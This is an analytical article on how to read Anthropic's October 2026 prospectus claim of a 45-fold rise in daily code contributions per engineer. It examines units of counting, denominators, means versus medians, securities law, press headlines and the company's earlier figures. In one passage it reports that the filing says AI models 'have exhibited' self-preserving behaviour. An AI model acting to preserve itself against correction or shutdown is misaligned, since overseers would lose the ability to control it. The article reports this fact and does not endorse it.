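# Anthropic's October 2026 figure for daily code contributions per engineer

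## How code contributions are counted

Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, that average daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 were over 45 times the 2024 average. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the company also stressed that the figure measures code volume and does not represent an equal gain in engineering productivity.

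A code contribution here means code that an engineer, or an AI agent working for one, adds to the company's shared code. The daily average per engineer is the total contributions in a period divided by the number of engineers and the number of days. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a contribution and who counts as an engineer. Two companies doing the same work could decide differently and publish very different averages.

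### From a request to merged code

A software company keeps its shared code in repositories, which are collections of files with a record of every change. Suppose an engineer wants to repair a broken export button. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on how AI speeds up the company's own work, uses this as an example of the kind of task a new employee gets.

A few years ago, the engineer would have found the faulty lines and retyped them, perhaps pasting in a chatbot's suggestion. Now the engineer describes the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files, run commands and work through a programming task in several steps. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs on the company's Claude models. The agent finds the code behind the button, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Nothing is counted at this stage, however many drafts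 the agent discards, because the shared code has not changed.

The first unit that can be counted is the commit, a saved set of edits with an author's name, a date and a short description. One repair can be a single commit or a dozen, because some people and agents commit after every small step and others wait until the end. Many teams also squash several commits into one when they accept the work. Commit totals therefore depend heavily on working habits. Anthropic notes that commits on GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is developed, rose from about one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year.

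Next, the engineer or the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code. Automatic tests run on it and a reviewer reads it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. If the reviewer asks for corrections, the agent adds more commits to the same pull request. Finally, someone merges it, which adds the changes to the shared code. The essay counts lines of code at this point, so its figure excludes drafts and rejected proposals.

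Even after the merge, there are several ways to count lines. Git, the usual software for tracking changes, compares each file before and after and lists the lines added and the lines removed. An edited line counts as one line removed and one added. If the repair replaces 12 old lines with 15 new ones and adds a 40-line test, it adds 55 lines and removes 12. That is 67 "lines changed", but a net growth of 43 lines.

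The gap is wider for other kinds of work. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 200 clear ones has added 200 lines, changed 700 and shrunk the code by 300. If a team merges a 400-line change, reverts it when something breaks, and later merges it again, that one piece of work counts as 800 added lines and three merged pull requests.

### One feature, one pull request or four

Pull requests seem a better unit than lines because each is supposed to be a coherent piece of work that someone has checked, but engineers choose how much code to put in each one. For example, a feature that lets customers download their data as a spreadsheet might need 60 lines to change the database, 150 on the server, 90 for the page the customer sees and 100 for tests, which an engineer could submit as one pull request or as four.

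An engineer can submit a 400-line feature as one pull request or as four smaller ones that are easier to review. The customer gets the same feature and the line count is the same, but splitting the work makes the pull-request count four times as high. A team that moved to smaller pull requests over a year would therefore appear to have sped up by pull-request count. The line count can also double while the pull-request count stays the same, for example if an agent writes the feature in 800 lines where a person would have needed 400.

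Anthropic sells a dashboard that shows companies both numbers, with and without Claude Code's help. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, Anthropic's announcement of the dashboard, acknowledges that pull requests alone are an incomplete measure of a team's speed, but says the company has found them a close proxy for what teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs. The dashboard identifies code the agent helped with by matching Claude Code session records to commits and pull requests on GitHub, and includes only high-confidence matches. This method affects any statement about the share of code that AI wrote, but not the total.

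### What goes into the total

Anyone compiling the total must first choose which repositories to count. A company may have one for the product its customers use and others for experiments, internal tools and abandoned prototypes. The count can include all of them or only the code that runs the product.

The same problem is worse for scripts that someone runs only once. An engineer might ask an agent for a 300-line program to draw a chart, look at the chart and never open the program again. The code was useful, but most people would not think of it as part of the company's software. Whether such code is counted can greatly change estimates of how much code AI writes. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of merged lines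 across Anthropic. For all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once, it estimated that AI's share at the same time was probably closer to 90%, though this was hard to measure.

Programming tools also generate some files that neither people nor AI write. Adding one outside package to a project, for example, can change thousands of lines in the file that lists the exact version of every package. Some counts exclude generated files, but at least one of Anthropic's apparently did not. When Anthropic explained its estimate of how much merged code Claude had written, it said the remaining lines included auto-generated code.

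Very large changes can also distort line counts. Copying an outside library into a repository may add 200,000 lines in an afternoon, and so may renaming a folder if the counting software treats the moved files as new. An analyst can set a ceiling, so that any change above, say, 1,000 lines counts as 1,000. This limits the distortion but also undercounts real work submitted in large changes, which agents can produce.

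For a ratio between two years, the size of these distortions matters less than whether they grew. If generated files doubled everyone's line count in both 2024 and 2026, the ratio would stay the same. Throwaway scripts could change it if their share of the code grew. If each engineer merged 100 lines a day and wrote another 10 in scripts in 2024, and both numbers were 1,000 in 2026, merged code would have risen tenfold, but the total including scripts would have risen from 110 to 2,000, or about 18-fold.

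A slow starting year could also distort a ratio. This doesn't seem to be a large concern here, since Anthropic reports that lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 through 2024.

### Who goes into the denominator

A per-engineer figure depends on who counts as an engineer, and job titles are a poor guide to who writes code. Managers write some code, and with agents so do people in sales or finance. One solution is to divide by active contributors, meaning everyone who contributed code within a set period. Anthropic defined an active contributor as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months" in a chart it published in June, quoted by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems.

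Under that rule, someone who corrected a spelling mistake last winter counts as much in the denominator as a full-time engineer. If ten engineers contribute 100 lines a day each, and ten colleagues from other departments begin contributing 5 lines a day each, the company's daily total rises from 1,000 lines to 1,050, but its average falls from 100 to 52.5. Conversely, if occasional contributors stopped, the average would rise without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much of Anthropic's increase.

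A company could instead divide by engineers alone. It would then have to remove the salespeople's code from the numerator, or the engineers would get credit for it.

Agents have increased the mismatch between the numerator and the denominator, because the numerator includes their code while the denominator includes only people. When one engineer runs ten agents at once, all of their code counts as that engineer's contribution. This is a reasonable way to measure how much code a company gets per employee. It also makes a multiple as high as 45 possible, since no one types 45 times faster than in 2024.

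### The mean and the median

An average in this sense is a mean, the total divided by the number of people, and one person can change it greatly. Suppose ten engineers each contribute 100 lines a day. Two years later, nine of them still do, but the tenth now directs a group of agents and contributes 10,000. The total has risen from 1,000 lines to 10,900 and the mean from 100 to 1,090, a 10.9-fold increase. The median, the middle value when the ten are ranked by output, is still 100.

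| Daily lines from ten engineers | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten contribute 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine contribute 100, one contributes 10,000 | 10,900 | 1,090 | 100 |
| The same, but the 10,000 lines are one change under a 1,000-line ceiling | 1,900 | 190 | 100 |
| All ten contribute 1,090 | 10,900 | 1,090 | 1,090 |

The second and fourth rows have the same mean but describe very different workplaces. In the second, if agents wrote all of the tenth engineer's code, AI wrote 92% of the company's code, even though the other nine engineers may never have used it. So the multiple and the AI share can both be large without any change in how most people work. For the mean in this example to rise 45-fold, either the tenth engineer alone would have to contribute 44,100 lines a day or all ten would have to contribute 4,500 each.

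The third row shows that a ceiling can reduce the figure substantially, but its effect depends on how engineers divide their code into changes. If the tenth engineer had split the same code into ten changes of 1,000 lines, the ceiling would not have removed any of it.

The mean is more useful for planning how many reviewers or servers the company needs, because multiplying it by the number of engineers gives the total. The median is a better guide to the experience of an ordinary engineer. The two are easy to mix up in writing. Anthropic described its earlier, eightfold increase as applying to "engineers on average" in one place and to "the typical engineer" in another. Many readers would take the second phrase to mean the median, but Kwa treats the increase as a mean.

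### The older case against counting lines

Software engineers distrusted this kind of measure long before AI wrote any code. In his 1988 essay *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that counting lines as a programmer's output encourages people to write insipid code, and that anyone who insists on counting should speak of "lines spent" rather than "lines produced". Colleagues will later have to read, test and repair every line. If two programs do the same job equally well, the shorter one is usually better, but it scores lower on a line count.

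Part of the objection is that people paid by the line will write more lines. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for the number of lines they write, which would remove that incentive. It accepts the rest of the objection, calling lines of code an imperfect measure of "quantity over quality" and saying that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Agents can pad code without any incentive from a manager. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. Kwa reports that among the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds, the code added per completed pull request was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as large when they could use AI. The range is wide, the sample is small and the models are now old, so this is weak evidence of the size of the effect at Anthropic in 2026. Because AI makes code easier to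 write, people also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. Each line of that tool would count as much as a line of the project itself.

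## The October 2026 filing and its 45-fold figure

The 45-fold figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. A company files an S-1 to describe its business, finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing has more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. Two short claims in the filing are about how the company's own code is written.

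Anthropic stated that Claude had written "over 90% of the contributions to our codebase" in September, as quoted by van Ess (2026) in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*. *Claude Code*, Amplifying's profile of the product on a website that tracks coding agents, reports that Anthropic also put average daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter (July through September) at over 45 times the average for all of 2024.

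A 45-fold rise is about five and a half doublings. If volume stayed flat until the end of 2024, as Anthropic's earlier data on merged lines suggest, it then doubled on average every three and a half months over the roughly nineteen months to the middle of the third quarter of 2026. Growth was probably less even than that. A steady pace would have given a multiple of about 25 in the second quarter, but Anthropic reported only eight, though it may have counted differently.

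Anthropic amended the filing several times before the shares went on sale. It filed the first amendment, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 2, a week after the original. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, pointed out that the original had left third-quarter revenue blank. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, summarizes the additions as $17.0 billion of revenue, an operating loss of $567 million, $895.4 billion of computing commitments and new text on AI safety. Rijo doesn't mention a new code figure, which is weak evidence that the code passage stayed the same, because the press would probably not have reported a small change of wording.

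Anthropic published a code statistic for the third quarter a week before it published its revenue for the same quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that 26 days was too little time to prepare full quarterly results to the standard of an S-1. Counting code is quicker, since a program can total it from the repositories' records. The two kinds of number are also checked differently, because auditors examine a company's annual financial statements, which don't include counts of code contributions.

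### What the two claims leave open

The sentence van Ess quotes contains no unit, so a "contribution" could be a line, a commit or a pull request. Amplifying describes the 45-fold figure as "code volume", which suggests lines, but its summary gives no definition either. The two claims may not use the same unit.

Claude's share can differ substantially depending on whether the company counts contributions or lines. Suppose Claude makes 90 of every 100 contributions, and its contributions average 300 lines while people's average 100. Claude would then have written 90% of the contributions but 27,000 of the 28,000 lines, or 96%. If the company counted lines for one claim and pull requests for the other, nobody could safely combine the two claims.

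Several other choices would change the figures:

- Which repositories and kinds of files Anthropic counted, and whether it put a ceiling on very large changes.
- Who counts as an engineer. Nolan reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom do other jobs. The new figure may or may not follow the twelve-month rule behind Anthropic's June chart.
- What "written by Claude" means for mixed work. An engineer might rewrite 20 lines of a 100-line draft before merging it. The company could credit Claude with 100 lines, with 80, or with none if it credits whoever submitted the change.
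- Whether the rules stayed the same from 2024 to 2026. A definition that suits agents working in parallel may not have existed in 2024, in which case someone had to apply it to the old records afterwards.

The 45-fold figure would be easier to assess with its inputs, which are available for another per-person figure from the same week. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue per employee of $6.6 million, slightly below the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. The accompanying note explains that this is revenue over the past twelve months divided by the latest reported headcount, so readers who prefer another method can recalculate it from the revenue and headcount. For the 45-fold figure, Amplifying's summary gives only the ratio between lines per engineer in 2024 and 2026, not the number for either year.

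Both claims include the word "over", so each figure is a minimum. The true multiple could be 45.2 or 49. Companies often round down this way in legal documents because a minimum is hard to get wrong. Claude's share could likewise be anything from just above 90% to nearly 100%. The Decoder, a technology news site, had already used "over 90%" in its headline about Anthropic's June essay, so the share could have risen a good deal since then without the phrase changing.

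### The legal reason to be careful

US law requires a company to register shares with the SEC before offering them to the public, so that buyers can judge what they are buying. Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. Van Ess counted seven versions, including the public filing of October 26, and found that the wording changed between them. For example, Anthropic wrote in the October 9 draft that its models "may exhibit" self-preserving behaviour, but wrote in the public version that models, including its own, "have exhibited" it.

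SEC review does not confirm the 45-fold figure. The SEC's staff check a filing for missing or unclear disclosure and do not recount the code. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that any representation to the contrary is a criminal offence.

The pressure to be accurate comes mostly from buyers' right to sue. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the registered shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can be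 liable too, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company doesn't have that defence.

The October 26 document was a preliminary prospectus, and its cover warned that the information was incomplete and might change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, still carried that warning. It offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The shares began trading two days later. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so it covers the code claims if they were still included. Other fraud laws cover earlier statements that were knowingly false.

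Section 11 also limits damages by measuring a buyer's loss from the price paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports an offering price of $83 and a first trade at $111.50. Someone who bought at $111.50 could therefore count only losses below $83, and the company could reduce the damages further by showing that the shares fell for an unrelated reason.

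This should give a reader quite a lot of confidence that the number is not invented. Anthropic's lawyers and bankers had good reason to ask for the records behind it, and publishing a multiple of 12 as 45 would be a foolish risk in a document like this. The law protects readers much less against a flattering choice of measure. An investor who sued because the count included copied libraries, for example, would have to persuade a court that this made the statement misleading and that it mattered to the value of a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. The productivity caveat that TecStudio reported would make such a case even harder.

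### The commercial reasons to report it

Anthropic sells Claude Code, the tool it credits with writing the code, so the figure works as a customer testimonial from the seller. Companies deciding whether to buy the tool will want to know what heavy users get from it, and Anthropic's own engineers are among the heaviest users.

Code volume is also close to what Anthropic charges for. Many of its customers pay by usage, as Fried notes, so an agent that writes and tests more code usually brings in more money, even if the customer would have preferred less code. Amplifying reports from the S-1 that in the third quarter, users on Anthropic's plan for large organisations who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent approximately 20 times as much, or something under $1,500. Amplifying warns that this compares a high-spending group with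 an average, so it doesn't show what a typical user spends or that Claude Code caused the difference. Still, an investor could easily combine this disclosure with the 45-fold figure and imagine many more engineers working the way Anthropic's do.

Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a possible future in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz reads this as the core business plan in the S-1, and says that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A large rise in code output is evidence that engineers have handed one part of the work to AI, but much weaker evidence about the rest, such as deciding which experiments to run. Van Ess sets the over-90% sentence beside a warning in the same filing that using AI to build more capable AI "could also pose a considerable safety risk".

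CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, the most ever. With that much money involved, it is natural for a company to choose impressive numbers. This doesn't make the figure false, but it is a good reason to ask why Anthropic chose this measure over others, especially as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) had reported rising code per person ten days earlier in a more detailed company study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

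### From volume to productivity in the headlines

Most of the first-day attention went to subjects other than the 45-fold figure. Van Ess predicted that the coverage would be about money, and the headlines from Fortune and The Next Web were about revenue. Fried lists large customers, cash in the bank and revenue per employee as good signs for investors. Mowshowitz opens with ten takeaways that do not include the 45-fold figure.

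*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covered the November amendment, again under a financial headline. In the quarter when engineers added over 45 times as much code, revenue growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. This doesn't refute the code figure, because revenue depends on demand, prices and competitors, and new code can take months to affect any of them. But it shows why an investor shouldn't treat the multiple as a sign of how the business is doing.

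The headline of the TecStudio report is the clearest example of volume being presented as productivity. In English it reads roughly "Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code with 45x higher productivity". The article includes Anthropic's warning against that reading, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed it. The headline also joins the two numbers with "with", as though Claude's share of the code accounted for the whole gain.

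*90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), from the French technology publication LeMagIT, changes what the share refers to. Its headline means "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", but the sentence in the S-1 refers to contributions to Anthropic's codebase, which can include apps, billing systems and internal tools as well as the software for training models. The model itself is mostly a huge set of numbers learned in training, which nobody writes line by line. Van Ess uses a similar label, "Claude builds Claude", but prints the original sentence directly after it, so readers can see the difference.

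Amplifying's summary is the most careful of these. In three sentences, it keeps "over" in both claims, gives the month for one and the quarter for the other, and adds that the measures are company-reported and that code volume does not measure quality or productivity.

### Do people write more code than before, or less?

One can try to estimate how much code people still write by combining the two claims. Suppose the 2024 average was 1 unit of code per engineer per day, all of it written by people. The third-quarter average is then 45 units. If Claude wrote a share *s* of that, people and other tools wrote the remaining 45 × (1 − *s*) units.

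| Claude's share | Units written by Claude | Units from other sources |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 42.75 | 2.25 |
| 97.8% | 44 | 1 |
| 98% | 44.1 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 44.55 | 0.45 |

If Claude's share were 90%, each engineer would write 4.5 units themselves, over four times as much as in 2024. At 98%, they would write 0.9 units, slightly less than in 2024. The amount would be the same as in 2024 at a share of 44/45, or about 97.8%. Since "over 90%" could mean a share above or below that point, it is unclear from the two claims whether each engineer now writes more or less code than in 2024.

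The result is so sensitive because other sources account for so little of the total. Raising Claude's share from 90% to 95% halves the share from other sources, from 10% to 5%.

The first row looks implausible if "other sources" means people typing, since it would be strange for engineers to pass most of their coding to agents and also write 4.5 times as much by hand. Claude's true share may be well above 90%. Or the remainder may include code that no person wrote, such as the auto-generated files Anthropic mentioned when it explained an earlier estimate. The company may also credit Claude only where it has a clear record of Claude's involvement, which would count some of Claude's code as human.

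The 2024 baseline has a similar problem, because engineers were already pasting in code from chatbots that year. If AI wrote a fifth of the 2024 code, people wrote 0.8 units, and the break-even share rises to about 98.2%.

The same arithmetic gives the amount of growth Claude could account for. Output rose by 44 units, from 1 to 45. At a share of 90%, Claude wrote 40.5 units, equal to 92% of the rise if it wrote nothing in 2024. At 97.8% or more, its output covers the whole rise. But this only shows who wrote the lines. Engineers still decided what to ask for, and the company may have changed its tools, its projects or the size of its changes in the meantime. Measuring how much of the growth Claude caused would require knowing how much code the same engineers would have written without it.

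All of this also assumes that the two claims describe the same code over the same period, which isn't quite true. The share is for September alone and covers contributions to the whole codebase, possibly including those of people who are not engineers. The volume is an average per engineer over three months in which output was probably rising.

Suppose engineers averaged 30 units a day in July, 45 in August and 60 in September, with an equal number of days in each month. The quarterly average is 45, as reported. Suppose also that Claude's share was 80% in July, 85% in August and 90% in September. Code from other sources then came to 6 units a day in July, 6.75 in August and 6 in September, an average of 6.25. Applying September's 90% to the whole quarter would give 4.5, which is 28% too low. The September figure is correct, but Claude's share for the whole quarter is only about 86%.

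## Anthropic's earlier figures for pull requests, code volume and Claude's share

In the eleven months before the S-1, Anthropic and its staff gave at least four other figures for the rise in code per engineer, ranging from 1.67 times to eight times. Three are based on merged pull requests and one on lines of code, and they don't all start from the same date.

### Merged pull requests: from 67% to 200%

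When it launched its contribution dashboard in January 2026, Anthropic said that merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen 67% as more of its staff adopted Claude Code. The announcement gives no dates for the comparison.

Anthropic (2025) had already published the 67% figure on December 2, in a study of how its own engineers use AI, and linked it to the adoption of Claude Code across the engineering organisation. The study's survey took place in August 2025. If the company counted the pull requests at the same time, the figure covers only about the first six months after Claude Code's release and was out of date by January.

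Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, has given higher figures in interviews. Lenny's Wisdom's *Boris Cherny* (2026), a summary of a podcast episode from February 19, reports that "productivity per engineer" has risen 200%, or tripled, since Claude Code launched. "Productivity" seems to mean pull requests, because WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), a write-up of another interview, gives the same 200% for merges per engineer per day. In a third interview, also from early 2026, Cherny put the rise at 150%. He said the company measured it in pull requests and checked the result against commits and how long those commits lasted.

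Cherny's figure does not measure code volume, although it is easy to read it that way. Its baseline is the launch or adoption of Claude Code, which was publicly released in February 2025, but Anthropic's engineers had a prototype in late 2024.

WorkOS published the 200% figure on June 2, more than three months after the podcast. Cherny probably repeated an older number, or the interview took place well before the write-up, though merges per engineer may have stayed flat all spring. WorkOS also reports that the engineering organisation doubled over the same period. If both figures are right, the company was merging about six times as many pull requests a day. Such fast growth would normally lower the average per engineer, because new engineers take weeks to learn the code. WorkOS reports that at Anthropic this now takes about two days, since newcomers can ask Claude.

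### The eightfold figure and its quarterly series

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic switched from counting pull requests to counting lines of code. Its chart of code contributed per person begins in the second quarter of 2021 and stays flat until 2025. The table gives the later values, followed by the S-1 figure.

| Quarter | Multiple of the 2021–2024 level | Growth over the previous level |
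|---|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2× |
| Q2 2025 | 1.5 | 1.3× |
| Q3 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3× |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3× |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.3× |
| Q2 2026 (incomplete) | 8 | 1.4× |
| Q3 2026 (from the S-1, possibly under other rules) | over 45 | over 5.6× |

Anthropic attributes the first upturn to Claude starting to run code itself, instead of only suggesting code for an engineer to paste in. It attributes the steeper climb in 2026 to models that work alone for longer.

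The chart divides merged lines by active contributors, using the twelve-month definition that Kwa quotes. It caps very large changes at the 99th percentile, the size that only 1% of changes exceed. Its last quarter is incomplete because Anthropic published the essay before the end of June.

The baseline is harder to determine because the wording varies. Anthropic compares today's engineers with those of "2021-2025" at the start of the essay and with those of 2024 further down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the baseline in one caption as the time before coding agents. Kwa, who used the eightfold figure to estimate the effect on research, took the baseline to be 2021 through 2024.

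The choice of baseline years makes little difference. Output was flat from 2021 through 2024, so 2024 alone gives the same baseline as all four years. "2021–2025" may just mean "until the start of 2025", but if the baseline did include 2025, it would be about 16% higher, with each quarter weighted equally. An eightfold rise over the 2021–2024 baseline would then be a 6.9-fold rise over the 2021–2025 baseline.

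The pull-request counts offer a rough check on the line counts. In mid-2025, lines were at 1.5 to 1.9 times their old level and pull requests at 1.67 times theirs, if that count does date from August, so the average pull request was about as long as before. By the first quarter of 2026, lines had reached 5.8 times their old level and pull requests only 3 times theirs, so the average pull request had nearly doubled in length. Cherny's baseline may be early 2025, when lines were already at 1.2 times their old level. In that case, lines had risen 4.8-fold and the average pull request was about 1.6 times as long.

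The extra code in a longer pull request could be a bigger feature, more tests or just wordier code, so it's unclear how much finished work it represents. In early 2026, Anthropic's multiple was about 3 or nearly 6, depending on the unit used. Neither the S-1 coverage nor Anthropic's essay gives a pull-request count for the third quarter. If pull requests had risen about 20-fold by then, for example, the average one would be more than twice as long as in 2024.

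Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain but says it still indicates an acceleration. Both claims seem fair, since the series rises when the tools improve and the pull-request counts rise too, though by less. A multiple of 45 should overstate the gain even more, unless the extra code was better or more useful than the code before it.

### Claude's share depends on which code is counted

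In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In September, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The following month, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

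Ryan Greenblatt examined these statements for Redwood Research in October 2025 and concluded that the forecast had not come true. Greenblatt estimated that only a minority of teams had reached around 90% of merged lines. Part of the evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check.

The published figures for Claude's share look erratic when listed by date alone. They make more sense alongside the code they refer to:

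| Date | Claude's share | Code counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | All code that was at all useful | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% across teams | Code written with Claude Code's assistance | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
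| Mid-2026 | 90% or more | All code, with scripts and experiments | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | Anthropic's S-1 |

In the three rows for merged lines, Claude's share rises from a few percent to about half to more than four fifths in roughly fifteen months. The two broad estimates barely change between October 2025 and mid-2026. Someone who compared the broad estimate from October with the merged figure from May could even conclude that Claude's share had fallen.

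The January row is the hardest to interpret. Code written "with Claude Code's assistance" could include a file that an engineer mostly wrote by hand. But Anthropic may also have applied its dashboard's high-confidence rule, which would lower the figure.

Claude's share of the code also varies widely between teams. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from May 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code had written all of its own code for over six months. He added that the programs were fairly small and simple, and that the model still made mistakes in some customers' huge codebases. If teams like Claude Code's produced a quarter of Anthropic's merged code, Claude would have had to write about 73% of the other teams' code for the company average to reach 80%.

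Greenblatt guessed that a sensible version of Amodei's forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after March 2025, between December 2025 and June 2026. It may have taken slightly longer when measured by Claude's share of merged lines, which Anthropic reported as over 80% for May 2026 and over 90% for September. But the company says its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, so the true share in May could already have been near 90%. The period Amodei himself forecast ended in September 2025, a year before the month the S-1 describes.

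Greenblatt asked Anthropic to give the number in a more official document, with details of what it included. The S-1 is official, but the coverage of it gives less detail on measurement than one footnote in the June essay, which explains both the narrow and broad shares.

#### How much code sits outside the merged total

The gap between the narrow and broad shares gives a rough idea of how much code is never merged. Suppose Claude wrote exactly 80% of merged lines in mid-2026 and exactly 90% of all lines. Then people or other tools wrote 20 of every 100 merged lines. If Claude wrote all of the unmerged scripts and experiments, those 20 lines were 10% of the total, so the total was 200 lines, twice the merged volume.

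Greenblatt's estimates allow an even larger effect. With 50 of every 100 merged lines coming from elsewhere, a broad share of 75% implies 200 lines in total, and a broad share of 90% implies 500. So in October 2025, a company that counted every useful script might have reported two to five times as much code as one that counted only merged lines.

These numbers are rough. If people wrote some of the scripts themselves, the wider total would have to be larger to produce the same share. If flaws in Anthropic's attribution caused part of the gap between 80% and 90%, the wider total would be smaller. For instance, with a true merged share of 85%, it would fall from 200 lines to 150.

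An AI company's models also produce enormous amounts of code that nobody intends to use as software. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, it may write millions of attempted solutions. Greenblatt excluded these attempts and code better described as training data, but counted code for building the training tasks if human employees might plausibly have written it. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Anthropic included practice attempts in the 45-fold figure. If it had, the multiple would mostly measure how much training the company was doing.

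### From 8 to 45 in one quarter

Between the start of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, average output rose to eight times its old level. If the two figures are comparable, it reached 45 times that level in the next quarter, a 5.6-fold increase. The largest quarterly increase until then had been 2.3-fold. An increase of that size would have brought output to about 18 times the old level, and another 1.4-fold increase would have brought it to 11 times.

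Part of the gap comes from the incomplete second quarter. If output was rising fast, a count that stopped early missed the busiest weeks. Suppose the June chart included only April and May, and output grew at a constant rate from April to September. To average 8 in those two months and 45 in the third quarter, it would have to grow by about 62% a month:

| Month in 2026 | Multiple of the 2024 level |
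|---|---:|
| April | 6 |
| May | 10 |
| June | 16 |
| July | 26 |
| August | 42 |
| September | 67 |

The full second quarter would then average about 10.7, and the third-quarter figure would be 4.2 times as high. That increase is still nearly twice the previous record, and it requires output to double about every six weeks. If output had grown at the preceding quarter's slower rate, including the missing month would have raised the second-quarter figure from 8 to only about 8.5.

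#### Stronger models and more agents

The 2.3-fold increase came in the first full quarter after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic describes as its best model in November 2025, and Cherny stopped writing code by hand at about that time. So a strong model in the summer of 2026 could have caused another sudden jump.

It is less clear that a better model could produce a 5.6-fold jump. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, which is about 1.7-fold a quarter. If code volume had kept pace with task length, it would have gone from 8 to about 13. The essay also came too early to cover the models engineers used in the third quarter.

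Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported on November 3 that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration through AI "imminent", which suggests that the 45-fold rise in code had not yet brought one.

The evidence for agents working in parallel is more direct, though nearly all of it concerns one person. Cherny had five agents running during the February podcast. By May, hundreds and sometimes thousands ran each night for 5 to 20 hours, Cherny told Platformer. In June, Fortune's *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Cherny managed tens of thousands at once on some days.

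The number of agents is a poor measure of the amount of code, because many of them do other work. WorkOS describes hundreds that read social media posts, bug reports and internal messages to come up with product ideas, most of which are bad. Others search files or check a colleague's result. Cherny, as the head of the product, is also hardly typical, but a few unusual engineers can raise the average a lot. If nine engineers in ten had stayed at 8 times the 2024 level, the remaining one would have had to reach 378 times that level to bring the average to 45 times. That is less absurd for someone with thousands of agents running overnight than it seemed a year earlier.

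Anthropic said in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck, which counts against the increase being entirely real. If people had still been reading most changes carefully, they could not have approved 5.6 times as much code per engineer a few months later. So either agents took over much of the review, or much of the new code was for things that needed little review, such as experiments and internal tools.

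#### A different way of counting

The S-1's use of the word "contributions" does not by itself indicate a new definition. The June essay mostly uses "merge" or "ship" for engineers' code, but Anthropic also described the June chart as "code contributed per person, per quarter".

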